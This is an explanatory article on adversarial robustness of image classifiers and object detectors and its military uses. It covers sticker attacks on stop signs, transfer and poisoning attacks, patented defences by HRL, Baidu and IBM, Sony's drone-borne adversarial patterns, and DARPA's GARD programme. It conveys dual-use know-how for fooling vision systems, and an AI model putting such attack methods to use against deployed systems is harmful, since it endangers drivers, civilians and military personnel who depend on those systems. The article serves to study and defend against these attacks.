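# Adversarial robustness research and its military uses

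## What adversarial robustness is, and what makes an environment hostile

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it as the model's accuracy under the worst changes an opponent could make. It is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. The field's best-known experiments concern spam, road signs and faces. Its methods are dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military applications. For example, a technique that lets a driverless car recognise a defaced sign may also let a drone recognise a disguised vehicle.

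Natural robustness, which is separate from adversarial robustness, is how well a model performs under changes that nobody made deliberately, such as fog, dust or a worn sensor. A model can have one kind of robustness without the other, and on a battlefield it faces attacks and natural changes at the same time.

### From pixels to a label

A camera records an image as a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel and colour. A classifier takes those numbers, computes a score for every label on a fixed list, and outputs the label with the highest score. In a neural network, the numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear step. The last layer produces the scores. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the correct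 labels. The boundary between two labels consists of the images where their scores tie for highest, and a small change in the right direction can push an image near that boundary across it and change its label.

An object detector has to locate objects as well as classify them. YOLO, a widely used detector, divides the scene into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 per image, according to course slides from the University of Washington. Each box has a position, a size, a probability that it contains any object, and probabilities for 80 classes. The software discards most of the boxes as improbable. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign from a classifier has to change only one set of scores, but hiding it from a detector means lowering the stop-sign probability in every box that might cover the sign. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute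 of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) rate detectors as the harder target for this reason.

Classifiers and detectors also fail in different ways. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), gives the attack success rate as the main measure for classifiers, which is the percentage of altered inputs that the model gets wrong. For detectors it lists several measures, including the share of objects that vanish from the output and the rise in false detections. An army would treat these two failures differently, because a missed detection can let a tank through, while a false one can draw fire onto an empty field.

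### A small change in the right direction

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave the name "adversarial examples" to inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. They took images that a network classified correctly, searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing, and found one for every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after changes too faint to see.

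On images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, the network still classified 51% correctly after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 was added, even though the digits were hardly readable. Changes chosen to fool the network reduced its accuracy to 0%, and they were only about one sixteenth as large as the noise.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs little more than multiplication. Take a linear model, whose score is the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

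$$\text{score}(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Suppose the model takes 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100 by 100 grey image, and its weights have an average absolute value of 0.05. A positive score means "vehicle" and a negative one means "no vehicle". An attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 on average, so all 10,000 together lower it by 5.

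If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, most of the shifts cancel. The remainder typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so the score moves by about 0.0005 × 100 = 0.05 (a little more if the weights are of uneven size). An image with a score of 3 falls to −2 under the chosen change but stays very close to 3 under the random one. Random noise would have to change each pixel by about 1, the whole distance from black to white, to move the score by 5.

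The difference between random noise and deliberate attack also shows up in training. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a small digit-reading network and made it misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. They then trained the same type of network on images with one of two kinds of random noise added. The error rates under attack were 86.2% and 90.4%, so the noise gave almost no protection. Training on adversarial examples lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

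Natural changes can also do harm, because fog doesn't brighten or darken each pixel at random. Suppose 55% of the weights in the example are positive and 45% are negative, all of the same size. A haze that brightens every pixel by 0.1 then moves the score by 5, as much as the attacker did. Testing robustness to attacks doesn't replace testing robustness to natural changes, because a model that withstands every possible change of 0.01 per pixel may still fail in a haze ten times that strong.

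The arithmetic is exact for a linear model. Deep networks are also vulnerable, but researchers dispute whether the same arithmetic explains why. Many deep networks are piecewise linear, and on Goodfellow's account an image and its adversarial version should fall within the same linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found them in different pieces, with more boundaries between pieces along the attacker's direction than along a random one. Another possible cause, mentioned by Vassilev and colleagues, is that models rely on features that predict the label well but have little to do with what people perceive.

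### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs, with their correct labels, so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a single objective with two parts. The inner part is the worst loss that an attacker can cause on one input:

$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

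The outer part looks for the model that keeps this worst loss low on average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; W(\theta, x, y)$$

The input is $x$ and its correct label is $y$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from $\mathcal{S}$, the set of allowed changes. In the worked example, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change of at most 0.01 per pixel. $L$ is the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on the altered input, and the maximum gives the loss under the most damaging allowed change. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over pairs of inputs and labels from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of data on which the model will work. The minimum selects the weights that make this average as small as possible. Replacing the inner maximum with an average over random changes gives a formula for one kind of natural robustness.

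Nobody can search all of $\mathcal{S}$ for a deep network, so the inner maximum must be approximated. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the set, take small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and pull the image back whenever a step leaves the set. They then train the network on the result and repeat the search, because the worst change depends on the network's current weights. For some images they restarted this search 100,000 times and kept reaching similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attacker who relies on the same kind of gradient information would do much better.

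Their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they ran. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 46%. The robust networks also had to be considerably larger than ordinary ones, and Vassilev and colleagues add that the method usually lowers accuracy on clean data and takes much more computing. These drawbacks would be a problem for a small aircraft with a small processor.

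The set $\mathcal{S}$ is the more serious limit. Low worst-case loss gives a guarantee only against the changes in the set. Mądry and colleagues allowed a slight change to every pixel, so their guarantee does not cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues note from a cybersecurity perspective that the defender cannot know the full range of attacks a model will meet. They advise repeating the training from time to time with newly discovered attacks.

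### The altered stop sign

An attacker who edits a digital image controls every pixel, but has much less control over how a road sign appears to a camera. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the obstacles. The camera's distance and angle keep changing, as do the light and weather, and dirt settles on the lens or the sign. The attacker cannot change the background. Printers get colours slightly wrong, and a change too faint for the camera to register has no effect.

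They looked for one change that worked across many conditions, using photographs of signs at various distances, angles and light levels, along with synthetic variations. They confined the change to areas shaped like graffiti, which drivers tend to ignore. When they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, their classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

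These figures became famous, but the test behind them was limited. Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifiers themselves and knew everything about them. The classifiers worked on images already cropped to the sign. A person drove the car, and no automatic system acted on the output, so the test does not show whether a vehicle that combined many frames would have run the stop sign. Lu and colleagues replied with a paper titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). But Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to the YOLO detector, and the University of Washington slides include poster and sticker attacks on YOLO's second version.

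Both sides of that exchange were right about the systems they tested. A success rate applies only to a particular model, processing chain and attacker.

### What the attacker knows, can change and wants

Security researchers describe an attack with a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In the stop-sign work, the attacker had complete knowledge of the classifier, could alter the surface of the sign, and wanted one specific wrong label. Guo and colleagues call an attack with this kind of goal targeted; in an untargeted attack, any error is enough. Changing any part of the threat model changes the problem. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the attacker puts a dotted sticker on the camera lens instead of altering the scene. This requires access to the camera, and guarding the sign would not prevent it.

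Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by when they happen. Evasion takes place after training, when the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model, as in the stop sign example. Poisoning takes place during training, when the attacker corrupts the data or the model itself so that the model later misbehaves, sometimes only when a chosen trigger appears. In model extraction, the attacker submits inputs to a model, collects the outputs and infers the model's design or weights. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an exact copy is out of reach, but an approximate one is often enough to prepare the next attack.

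Researchers also classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals, which researchers assume mainly to find the worst case. A black-box attacker has little or no such access and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, for example when the attacker knows the model's design but not its weights.

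An attacker who lacks access to a model can use transfer, which means building an attack on a substitute model and using it against the real one. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer in 2013, even between networks with no training images in common, but the success rates were uneven. Examples made for one small network fooled a somewhat larger one 6.6% of the time, while examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time.

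Few opponents will be able to query a working missile seeker 1,000 times, but one who captures a drone can query it on a bench or take it apart. Eykholt and colleagues justified their white-box assumption similarly, arguing that anyone can buy a car and reverse-engineer it. Designers of equipment that armies lose in large numbers would be rash to rely on secrecy.

### What a battlefield adds

Weather and damage, such as smoke, dust, a cracked lens or a half-burnt vehicle, move the inputs away from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that the model learned from. This is a problem of natural robustness. It can also hinder an attacker, because mud and poor light can spoil a printed pattern.

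Jamming, the use of radio interference to block or distort signals, doesn't fit neatly into either kind of robustness, because an opponent chooses it but usually without regard to a model's weights. It may simply make data reach a learning system late, broken or not at all. Where jamming cuts the link to the operator, the model has to run on board, with nobody to check doubtful detections. Engineers often fit models onto small processors by storing the weights at lower precision, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that this amplifies errors and weakens adversarial robustness.

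Training data are scarce as well. Few labelled images exist of an opponent's newest equipment, and even fewer were taken in the relevant season and from the relevant height. Developers can fill the gap with public datasets, simulated scenes and models that others have already trained. Vassilev and colleagues note that relying on these models increases exposure to poisoned data and tampered components. It probably also makes evasion easier, since an opponent can download the same public model and use it as the substitute in a transfer attack.

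The opponent also watches how a system behaves. Soldiers who see a drone turn away from a vehicle under a certain kind of cover will use that cover again, while the drone's owner may not learn why it turned away, or may have lost the drone and its recordings. The laboratory counterpart is the adaptive attack, which a researcher designs against a specific defence after studying it. Vassilev and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues, who got past 13 published defences this way. Many defences have failed because their inventors tested them only against attackers who knew nothing about them.

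Shaza Arif's *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), an opinion article on the Australian Department of Defence website The Forge, lists where such an opponent could strike: sensors, communication links, and the points where people store and label data. Arif foresees evasion attacks on radar and poisoned sonar classifiers that confuse friendly ships with hostile ones. Such attacks could lead to friendly fire or unintended escalation. The article reports no incident of this kind, so its scenarios are better treated as things to test.

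Three civilian settings help to show which of these difficulties are peculiar to war.

| Setting | Opponent | Physical conditions | How the defender finds out about failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Occasional; can reach the signs, seldom the car | Weather, distance and angle all vary | Recorded drives, followed by software updates |
| Airport face check | Motivated individuals, with staff nearby | Fixed camera, steady light | Staff can stop a traveller and look again |
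| Spam filter | Constant, quick to adapt | None | User reports and a steady supply of new mail |
| Battlefield | Organised, armed, quick to adapt | Weather, smoke, damage, jamming | Often slowly or never |

Of the four, the spam filter faces the opponent most like an enemy in war. Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples against such filters to 2004, nine years before the images misclassified as ostriches. They also describe large campaigns around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its filter in their favour. Yet the filter's owner sees every message intact and can correct the model continually. Airports have the calmest physical conditions of the four, close to those in which Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames. Remote checks lack these conditions. The identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000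 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

Real attackers often don't use optimisation. Researchers cited by Vassilev and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. A soldier with a net and paint doesn't need optimisation either. The mathematically worst change of 0.01 per pixel may never occur in the field, and a model that resists it may still fail on a painted object.

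Arif recommends using several independent kinds of sensor, so that an attack on one does not disable the whole system. This is sensible, but the sensors must be truly independent. Vassilev and colleagues report that models that combine several kinds of data can still fail when an attacker alters only one kind, unless their designers have specifically worked to prevent this. Arif's other main remedy is to have a person check the output, which requires a working communications link and sacrifices some of the speed that makes armies want the software.

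### Why the same work serves both sides

The robust training objective has the same form in civilian and military uses. Automatic target recognition, the software that finds and classifies military objects in sensor data, can use the same kinds of classifier and detector as a car. An engineer who moves from road signs to armoured vehicles replaces $\mathcal{D}$ with other images and $\mathcal{S}$ with other allowed changes, and can keep the rest of the method. The hard part is choosing $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{S}$ realistically, because no one knows much in advance about the next battlefield or opponent.

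The objective also makes defence depend on attack, because training a model this way requires a program that solves the inner maximum, and that program is an attack. Mądry and colleagues published their complete code in 2017, along with an open challenge to break their networks.

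## Three patents on protecting and fooling machine vision

Mądry and colleagues gave their code away, but companies patent methods of this kind. Researchers from HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, and from Baidu USA, a branch of the Chinese internet company Baidu, have patented ways to make object recognition harder to fool. Sony holds a patent on fooling it to keep drones out of an area. Whether these inventions have an obvious military use depends on what the patents cover and how well the methods work.

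### What a patent covers

A US patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. The government can still use the invention without permission if it pays, and it can order applicants to keep sensitive inventions secret. The patent document has two main parts, a description and a list of numbered claims. The description explains the invention with drawings and examples, and often mentions many possible uses. The claims define what the owner can stop others from doing.

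An independent claim stands on its own, while a dependent claim refers to another claim and adds a condition, so it covers less. A product falls under a claim only if it has every element of the claim, or a close equivalent. For instance, a claim to a drone with a camera and a parachute does not cover a drone with only a camera. A claim that doesn't specify a user is therefore broader than one that does. A claim to a method of detecting vehicles would apply to both a car maker and an arms maker.

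Patent examiners check that an invention is new, useful and not obvious to a skilled person, and that the description would allow such a person to build it. They do not normally test the invention, so an inventor can patent something that has worked only in a small trial or that nobody has built yet.

### Recognising an object by its parts

Payton, Kolouri and Hoffmann describe HRL's method in *Process to make machine object detection robust to adversarial attacks* (2024), US patent 12,008,079. They want to force an attacker to alter several aspects of a scene at once, and consistently. A sticker that makes one corner of a stop sign look wrong should then fail, because the rest of the sign still looks like a stop sign.

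The image first passes through a neural network with sparse activations, meaning that only a few of its neurons respond to any one image. Training penalizes neurons that are neither fully off nor fully on, and also penalizes the total activity in each layer. The reasoning is similar to that for the linear model, where 10,000 tiny changes shifted the score by 5. If only 500 of those inputs affected the score, with the same average weight, the shift would be 0.25. Payton and colleagues accept that sparse activations only force the attacker to make larger changes.

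HRL handles larger changes with a classifier that detects outliers. An ordinary classifier assigns a label to every possible input, including those far from any training image, so it can label a very strange input with high confidence. HRL's classifier also learns how the training images are distributed, and it gives low certainty to any input far from all of them, whichever side of the decision boundary the input falls on.

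The system treats the result as an initial hypothesis and checks it against the object's parts. Labelling the parts by hand in thousands of training images would be too expensive, so the system finds the parts itself. It looks for groups of neurons that respond together to clean images, maps each group back to a patch of the image, and sorts similar patches into clusters. In pictures of cars, the clusters might correspond to wheels, headlights and doors.

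Each cluster has its own autoencoder, a network that compresses a patch into a few numbers and then redraws it. An autoencoder trained on wheels redraws wheels well and most other things badly. In an example from Payton and colleagues, the part classifier mistakes an altered S on a stop sign for a 4. The autoencoder for 4s redraws the patch badly, and the large error reveals the mismatch. The system also estimates the probability that someone has attacked the part.

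Another network then selects the image region most likely to support the current hypothesis, masks the rest and sends the region to the part classifier. Payton and colleagues call this step foveated, after the fovea, the small area of sharp vision in the human eye. Training rewards the network for reaching the right answer with high certainty after examining as few regions as possible. The system updates its hypothesis after each region and stops when its certainty passes a threshold, which the user can set higher for critical tasks.

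Masking is meant for stickers in particular. A small, strong pattern can dominate the activity of a whole network even if most of the image is untouched, and examining other regions separately excludes that pattern. The system can also examine regions outside the object, such as the parts of a road junction that usually surround a stop sign.

Other researchers have pursued similar ideas. Route Fifty's *What's wrong with this picture?* (2020) described a project that checks whether a stop sign fits the crosswalk lines and street names around it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, paid for it with a $1 million grant. In *SAFER-AiD* (2025), Liu, Ts'o and colleagues built an academic defence based on the contrast between sharp central vision and coarse peripheral vision.

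### How the other parts outvote an attacked letter

The updating step uses ordinary probability. If $c$ is a possible label and $z_1, \dots, z_M$ are the parts that the system has looked at, the probability of seeing those parts on an object with that label is

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_M\mid c)=p(z_1\mid c)\;p(z_2\mid c,z_1)\cdots p(z_M\mid c,z_1,\dots,z_{M-1})$$

Each factor depends on the parts already seen. For example, someone who has just seen the boot of a car should expect tail lights next, not headlights.

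Payton and colleagues do not give a formula for combining these factors with the attack probability. A simple rule is enough for an illustration. Suppose there are ten kinds of part, and an attacked part may look like any of them with equal probability, whatever the object. If the attack probability is $a$, the factor for that part becomes

$$\tilde p(z\mid c)=(1-a)\,p(z\mid c)+0.1\,a$$

Now suppose a stop sign has an altered S. The alteration has misled the initial classifier, which gives "speed limit" a probability of 90% and "stop" 10%. The part classifier reads the S as a 4. If a 4 has a probability of 0.5 on a speed-limit sign and 0.01 on a stop sign, this reading, taken at face value, favours "speed limit" by 50 to 1. With an attack probability of 0.9, these probabilities become 0.14 and 0.091, and the reading favours "speed limit" by only about 1.5 to 1.

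The system then looks at the T, the P and a corner of the red octagon, all intact. If each part, given those already seen, is ten times as likely on a stop sign as on a speed-limit sign, the probability of "stop" changes as follows.

| After looking at | The 4 taken at face value | The 4 discounted as a likely attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
| The altered S | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| The T | 2.2% | 41.9% |
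| The P | 18.2% | 87.8% |
| The corner | 69.0% | 98.6% |

The intact parts outweigh the rest in both columns, but the system passes a threshold of, say, 95% only when the discount is applied. Without it, the system would have to keep looking.

To defeat the defence in this example, an attacker would have to alter both the S and the T so well that the system reads "45" and assigns no attack probability to either part. If the 5 is as misleading as the 4, the two together favour "speed limit" by 2,500 to 1. The P and the corner can't outweigh that, so the probability of "stop" ends at about 0.4%. The defence therefore depends on how accurately it estimates the attack probability, and a determined attacker would try to manipulate that estimate too.

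### What HRL tested and what it claimed

Payton and colleagues tested two elements of the system, the division into parts and the classifier based on autoencoders. The task was to decide whether photographs of German traffic signs showed a stop sign. An ordinary network classified 99.8% of the unaltered images correctly. They then ran a well-known white-box attack at increasing strength against three systems: the ordinary network, a network trained with an adversarial method adapted from Mądry and colleagues, and their own. Their system was much more accurate than the others, particularly under strong attacks. It needed about twice as much computation as the ordinary network, or two milliseconds per image on one graphics processor, and it trained twice as fast as the adversarially trained network.

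This result is encouraging, but the attack changed digital pixels, and Payton and colleagues designed the repeated checking of regions largely to counter stickers. They tested neither the checking nor any stickers. They also do not explain how the attack handled the division into parts. White-box attacks generally follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a processing step can hide the gradient without making the system any safer. Payton and colleagues cite the paper that made this weakness famous, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Only an adaptive attack on HRL's system would show whether a hidden gradient explains the result.

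Claim 1 requires the sparse network, the outlier-detecting classifier, the choice of regions, the part classifier, the attack probability and repeated updating up to a threshold. It also requires "controlling an action performed by an autonomous platform" based on the label. The tested system, as described, lacked several of these elements, so it would probably fall outside the claim.

Dependent claim 6 narrows "platform" to a vehicle that carries out a driving operation, which implies that the word covers more than that in claim 1. Payton and colleagues give robots, self-driving ground vehicles and uncrewed aircraft as examples. A drone that turned to follow a lorry after labelling it would seem to fit, whoever owned it. Software that only marked vehicles on satellite photographs for an analyst would seem to fall outside the claim, because it controls no platform.

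The ending may reflect patent law more than the needs of any particular customer. In an article on drone logistics, the American Intellectual Property Law Association (AIPLA) warns that claims to software alone can be challenged as ineligible for a patent. Tying a claim to a physical action is a common way to reduce that risk.

All three inventors appear in a list of papers on the website of HRL Laboratories, which suggests that HRL owns the patent. Boeing, a major arms maker, and the car maker General Motors have long owned HRL jointly, which fits an invention for both aircraft and cars. The patent describes one use in military terms, saying that drones need reliable vision for "intelligence, surveillance, and reconnaissance". HRL probably paid for the work itself, because the patent contains no statement of government funding, which US law requires for inventions made under a federal contract.

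HRL has done plenty of other work for the military, though. HRL Laboratories (2014) announced more efficient video recognition that built on algorithms from a DARPA programme aimed at recognising objects by day or night without human supervision. HRL Laboratories' *Radar that Learns to Identify Objects* describes research co-authored by Kolouri on classifying ships in radar images when few labelled examples exist. The Air Force Research Laboratory published another HRL report, *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning Architecture (STELLAR)* (2022), on systems that keep learning. None of this proves that the patented method went into a military product, but HRL already works with potential military customers for it.

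### Attacks on labels and on locations

HRL tested a classifier. Baidu USA's *Systems and methods for adversarially robust object detection* (US patent 11,037,025) describes a method for detectors, which are trained with one loss for wrong labels and another for badly placed boxes. An attacker can try to raise either loss.

Baidu's researchers found that an attack on an object detector's labels also harms its box positions, and vice versa. Both tasks use the same underlying network, and the detector uses labels and positions together when it removes duplicate boxes. But the two losses do not rise in quite the same direction, so a change that would greatly damage the labels may do less to the boxes. A search that follows the sum of the two losses can therefore end up with a compromise that does not especially harm either.

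Baidu's solution is to make two attacks on each training image and keep the worse one. Starting from a random small change, the program takes one step in the direction that raises the label loss and, separately, one step in the direction that raises the location loss. It compares the total loss on the two altered images, keeps the image with the larger total and trains the detector on it. In the notation used earlier for adversarial training, the objective for one image is

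$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\bar{x}\,\in\,\mathcal{S}_{\text{cls}}\cup\mathcal{S}_{\text{loc}}} L(\theta,\bar{x},y,b)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the altered image, $y$ the labels and $b$ the boxes. $\mathcal{S}_{\text{cls}}$ contains the allowed images that most worsen the label predictions, and $\mathcal{S}_{\text{loc}}$ those that most worsen the location predictions. $L$ is the sum of the classification and localization losses.

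In the main test, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The scores below are mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects, mislabels them or reports objects that are not there. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one enough. Baidu did not use DAG or RAP, two attacks from earlier papers, in training.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack on labels | Attack on locations | DAG | RAP |
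|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Against label attacks | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Against location attacks | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Against the summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Against the worse of two attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

The ordinary detector failed almost completely under attack, with its score falling to about 4 even when the attacker could change each pixel by only 2. It missed horses and people and reported potted plants that weren't there. Baidu's method scored best against three of the four attacks and close to the best against the fourth. The detector trained against label attacks resisted location attacks better than the one trained against location attacks, which in turn resisted label attacks better. This fits the finding that the two tasks share weaknesses.

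Attacks built on other detectors hardly affected Baidu's. It scored between 49.2 and 49.5 against them, slightly higher than on unaltered images, though the difference is probably not meaningful. An opponent who downloaded a public model and relied on these attacks transferring to Baidu's detector would have failed.

Making the detector robust lowers its score on unaltered images by a third, from 72.1 to 48.0. Assuming that scores average over images, which is only roughly true, the robust detector would do better overall only if an opponent altered more than about 46% of the images with DAG, or about 39% with RAP. Few opponents could alter so many. An army might still accept the lower score, because the images an opponent alters are likely to be the ones that contain something worth hiding.

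Baidu names surveillance and autonomous driving as uses and doesn't mention the military. Its researchers call the work an initial step and leave the problems with small objects for others to solve. That gap is serious for detecting vehicles from the air, because a lorry may cover only a few dozen pixels in an aerial image.

*Constraining neural networks for robustness through alternative encoding*, an IBM patent application by Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2022), describes a method meant to change what a network learns without generating attacks. Kevin Eykholt, the first-named inventor, also led the study of the altered stop sign. The method inserts a small layer just before the output and gives each label a code of ones and zeros. Training then ties a feature of the image to each position in the code.

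Suppose "stop" has the code 111000 and "speed limit" has 000111, and each of the six features can take a value from 0 to 1. The score for "stop" minus the score for "speed limit" is the sum of the first three features minus the sum of the last three. For a perfectly clear stop sign, the difference is 3. Each feature can change it by at most 1, so an attacker has to alter at least four of the six to reverse the result. The code limits how much each feature can affect the result, but it doesn't make the features themselves reliable, and an attack on the earlier layers might still alter four at once.

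IBM also distributes free software for testing and defending models. Companies often patent a method while giving away tools that help others use and test many different methods.

### Adversarial examples as an air defence

Sony's patent *Apparatus and method for defending a predetermined area* (US 12,366,434, 2025) uses adversarial examples as a defence against autonomous drones. Its main claim has three steps. The first generates one or more adversarial examples that can disrupt an autonomous drone's vision system. The second determines a position for each example from geographical information about the protected area or its surroundings. In the third, defending drones carry the examples and fly at those positions.

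The geography matters because an adversarial example works only if the intruder's camera sees it. A defender might place one where a valley or street channels approaching drones, or near a landmark the drones would navigate by. The claim requires drones to carry the examples, so it does not cover a pattern painted on a roof. It also concerns autonomous intruders that navigate or recognise things with machine learning. A human pilot watching the video might notice an odd pattern and fly on.

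The patent database TREA lists Sony Group Corporation as the owner and places the patent under F41, the international class for weapons, while HRL's patent is in the classes for computing. These classes describe an invention's subject, not its buyer, and Sony's main claim doesn't specify the defender or the area, which could be a stadium, an airport or an ammunition depot. The inventors' other work is not military either. According to Patent Leaderboard's page on one of them, *Olivier Elshocht*, he and two of his co-inventors also hold a 2025 patent on telling fraudulent transactions from genuine ones. Fraud detection, like spam filtering, also has to deal with opponents who adapt.

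Military researchers have proposed a similar idea. *A Research on Adversarial Example-based Passive Air Defense Method* (Yuk, Park and colleagues, 2023) proposes using adversarial examples to stop the vision systems of attacking drone swarms from recognising parked aircraft. The method is meant for South Korean air bases close to cities, where conventional air defences could harm civilians. The same reasoning would apply equally to a civilian airport, where falling debris from a downed drone could also hurt people.

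Sony's claim requires an example "adapted to disrupt" the intruder's vision, but a defender will rarely know which model the intruder uses. The example must therefore transfer to an unknown model, and it must also work in the air. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, point out that evasion attacks can be sensitive to an object's type, orientation, position and scale. When one drone flies towards another, the orientation, position and scale of whatever it carries change within seconds. A patterned umbrella has misled drones that follow a person, which makes the general idea plausible, but disrupting an intruder on its way to a target is a different problem.

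### How obvious is the military use?

The wording of the claims supports those who call the military use obvious. IBM's main claim ends with a classification that resists adversarial examples and mentions no user. HRL's ends with the control of a platform, and Sony's with defending drones that fly to chosen positions. The plain wording of all three would cover use by an army.

Civilian and military systems also share the failures that the patents address. In *Analysis of adversarial attack detection and response system*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues at South Korea's Agency for Defense Development warn that an adversarial patch on an object can make a military drone's reconnaissance mission fail, much as an altered stop sign can fool a civilian system. They conclude that drones need a system to detect and respond to such attacks. HRL's attack probability would fit naturally into such a system.

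However, a use listed in a patent is weak evidence that anyone plans it. Patent lawyers list applications freely because doing so takes little effort and may help later. Besides reconnaissance, HRL's patent mentions airbags and seatbelt tensioners, and it lists a floppy disk as one way to store the program. Baidu's patent includes smart watches among the computers that might run its detector.

"Obvious" also has a stricter meaning in patent law, which forbids patents on steps that a skilled person would find obvious. The US patent office granted Sony's patent, accepting that flying adversarial examples to positions chosen based on geography was not obvious in this sense. A particular way of achieving a military use can therefore require invention even when the general use is easy to imagine.

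A larger problem is that HRL and Baidu both tested their methods against attacks that adjust pixels all over a digital image. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, considers such attacks impractical in the physical world, because an opponent is unlikely to be able to inject noise directly into a distant sensor. It wants the Defense Department to judge attacks by whether an opponent could carry them out and what effect they would have. By that standard, little can be learned from either company's figures about a painted tank or a net.

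HRL's method would also be harder to use in war than on traffic signs. Stop signs in one country are nearly identical and designed to be seen, while armoured vehicles carry mud, branches and improvised cages, and damaged ones are missing parts. An outlier detector measures how unusual an input is, not whether someone tampered with it, so it might mistake an enemy's new vehicle for an adversarial attack because the training images contained nothing like it. A high certainty threshold would reduce hasty mistakes but require more looks at each object, which a fast drone may not have time for.

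A patent does not show that anyone uses the invention. Many companies patent methods they never build, and an owner can use a patent to stop competitors from using a good method. Evidence of military adoption would be a contract, a delivered product or a field trial in which soldiers tried to defeat the system. The test in HRL's patent shows only that part of its method recognised German stop signs better than two other networks did under one kind of digital attack.

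## DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run two programmes on adversarial attacks. GARD, launched in 2019, funded companies and universities to defend ordinary image, sound and video models and to publish what they learned. SABER, which DARPA opened to bidders in 2025, includes field trials and hires contractors to attack a self-driving ground vehicle and a drone under military secrecy rules.

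### A civilian example and a military sponsor

DARPA (2019) introduced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) with the example of an altered stop sign that a model read as a 45 mph speed limit sign. DARPA warned that a self-driving car would accelerate past such a sign, and wrongly described the fooled model as one used by a self-driving car.

In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, dated 12 February 2019, DARPA told bidders to plan for a start that December, though some later reports date the programme to 2022. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against whole classes of attack, and a realistic way to test them. The work was to last 48 months, starting with single sensors, then moving to several sensors, and then to combinations of different kinds of sensor.

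DARPA acknowledged in the call that most defences worked only against particular attacks, and that researchers increasingly suspected defending was much harder than attacking. It considered adversarial training promising, but noted that the method was slow and protected a model only against the kind of change its designers had chosen in advance.

DARPA barred GARD teams from attacking military systems or extending the work to military datasets, and required them to rely on published attacks instead of inventing new ones. It also excluded general robustness to noise, because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance.

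IBM, Google, the non-profit research organisation MITRE, the defence contractor Two Six Technologies and the University of Chicago built the shared tools. Intel led a four-year effort with the Georgia Institute of Technology. The University of Maryland received $3.1 million. *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, an announcement by the university's computing institute, UMIACS, lists copyright filters and terrorist-detection systems among those at risk.

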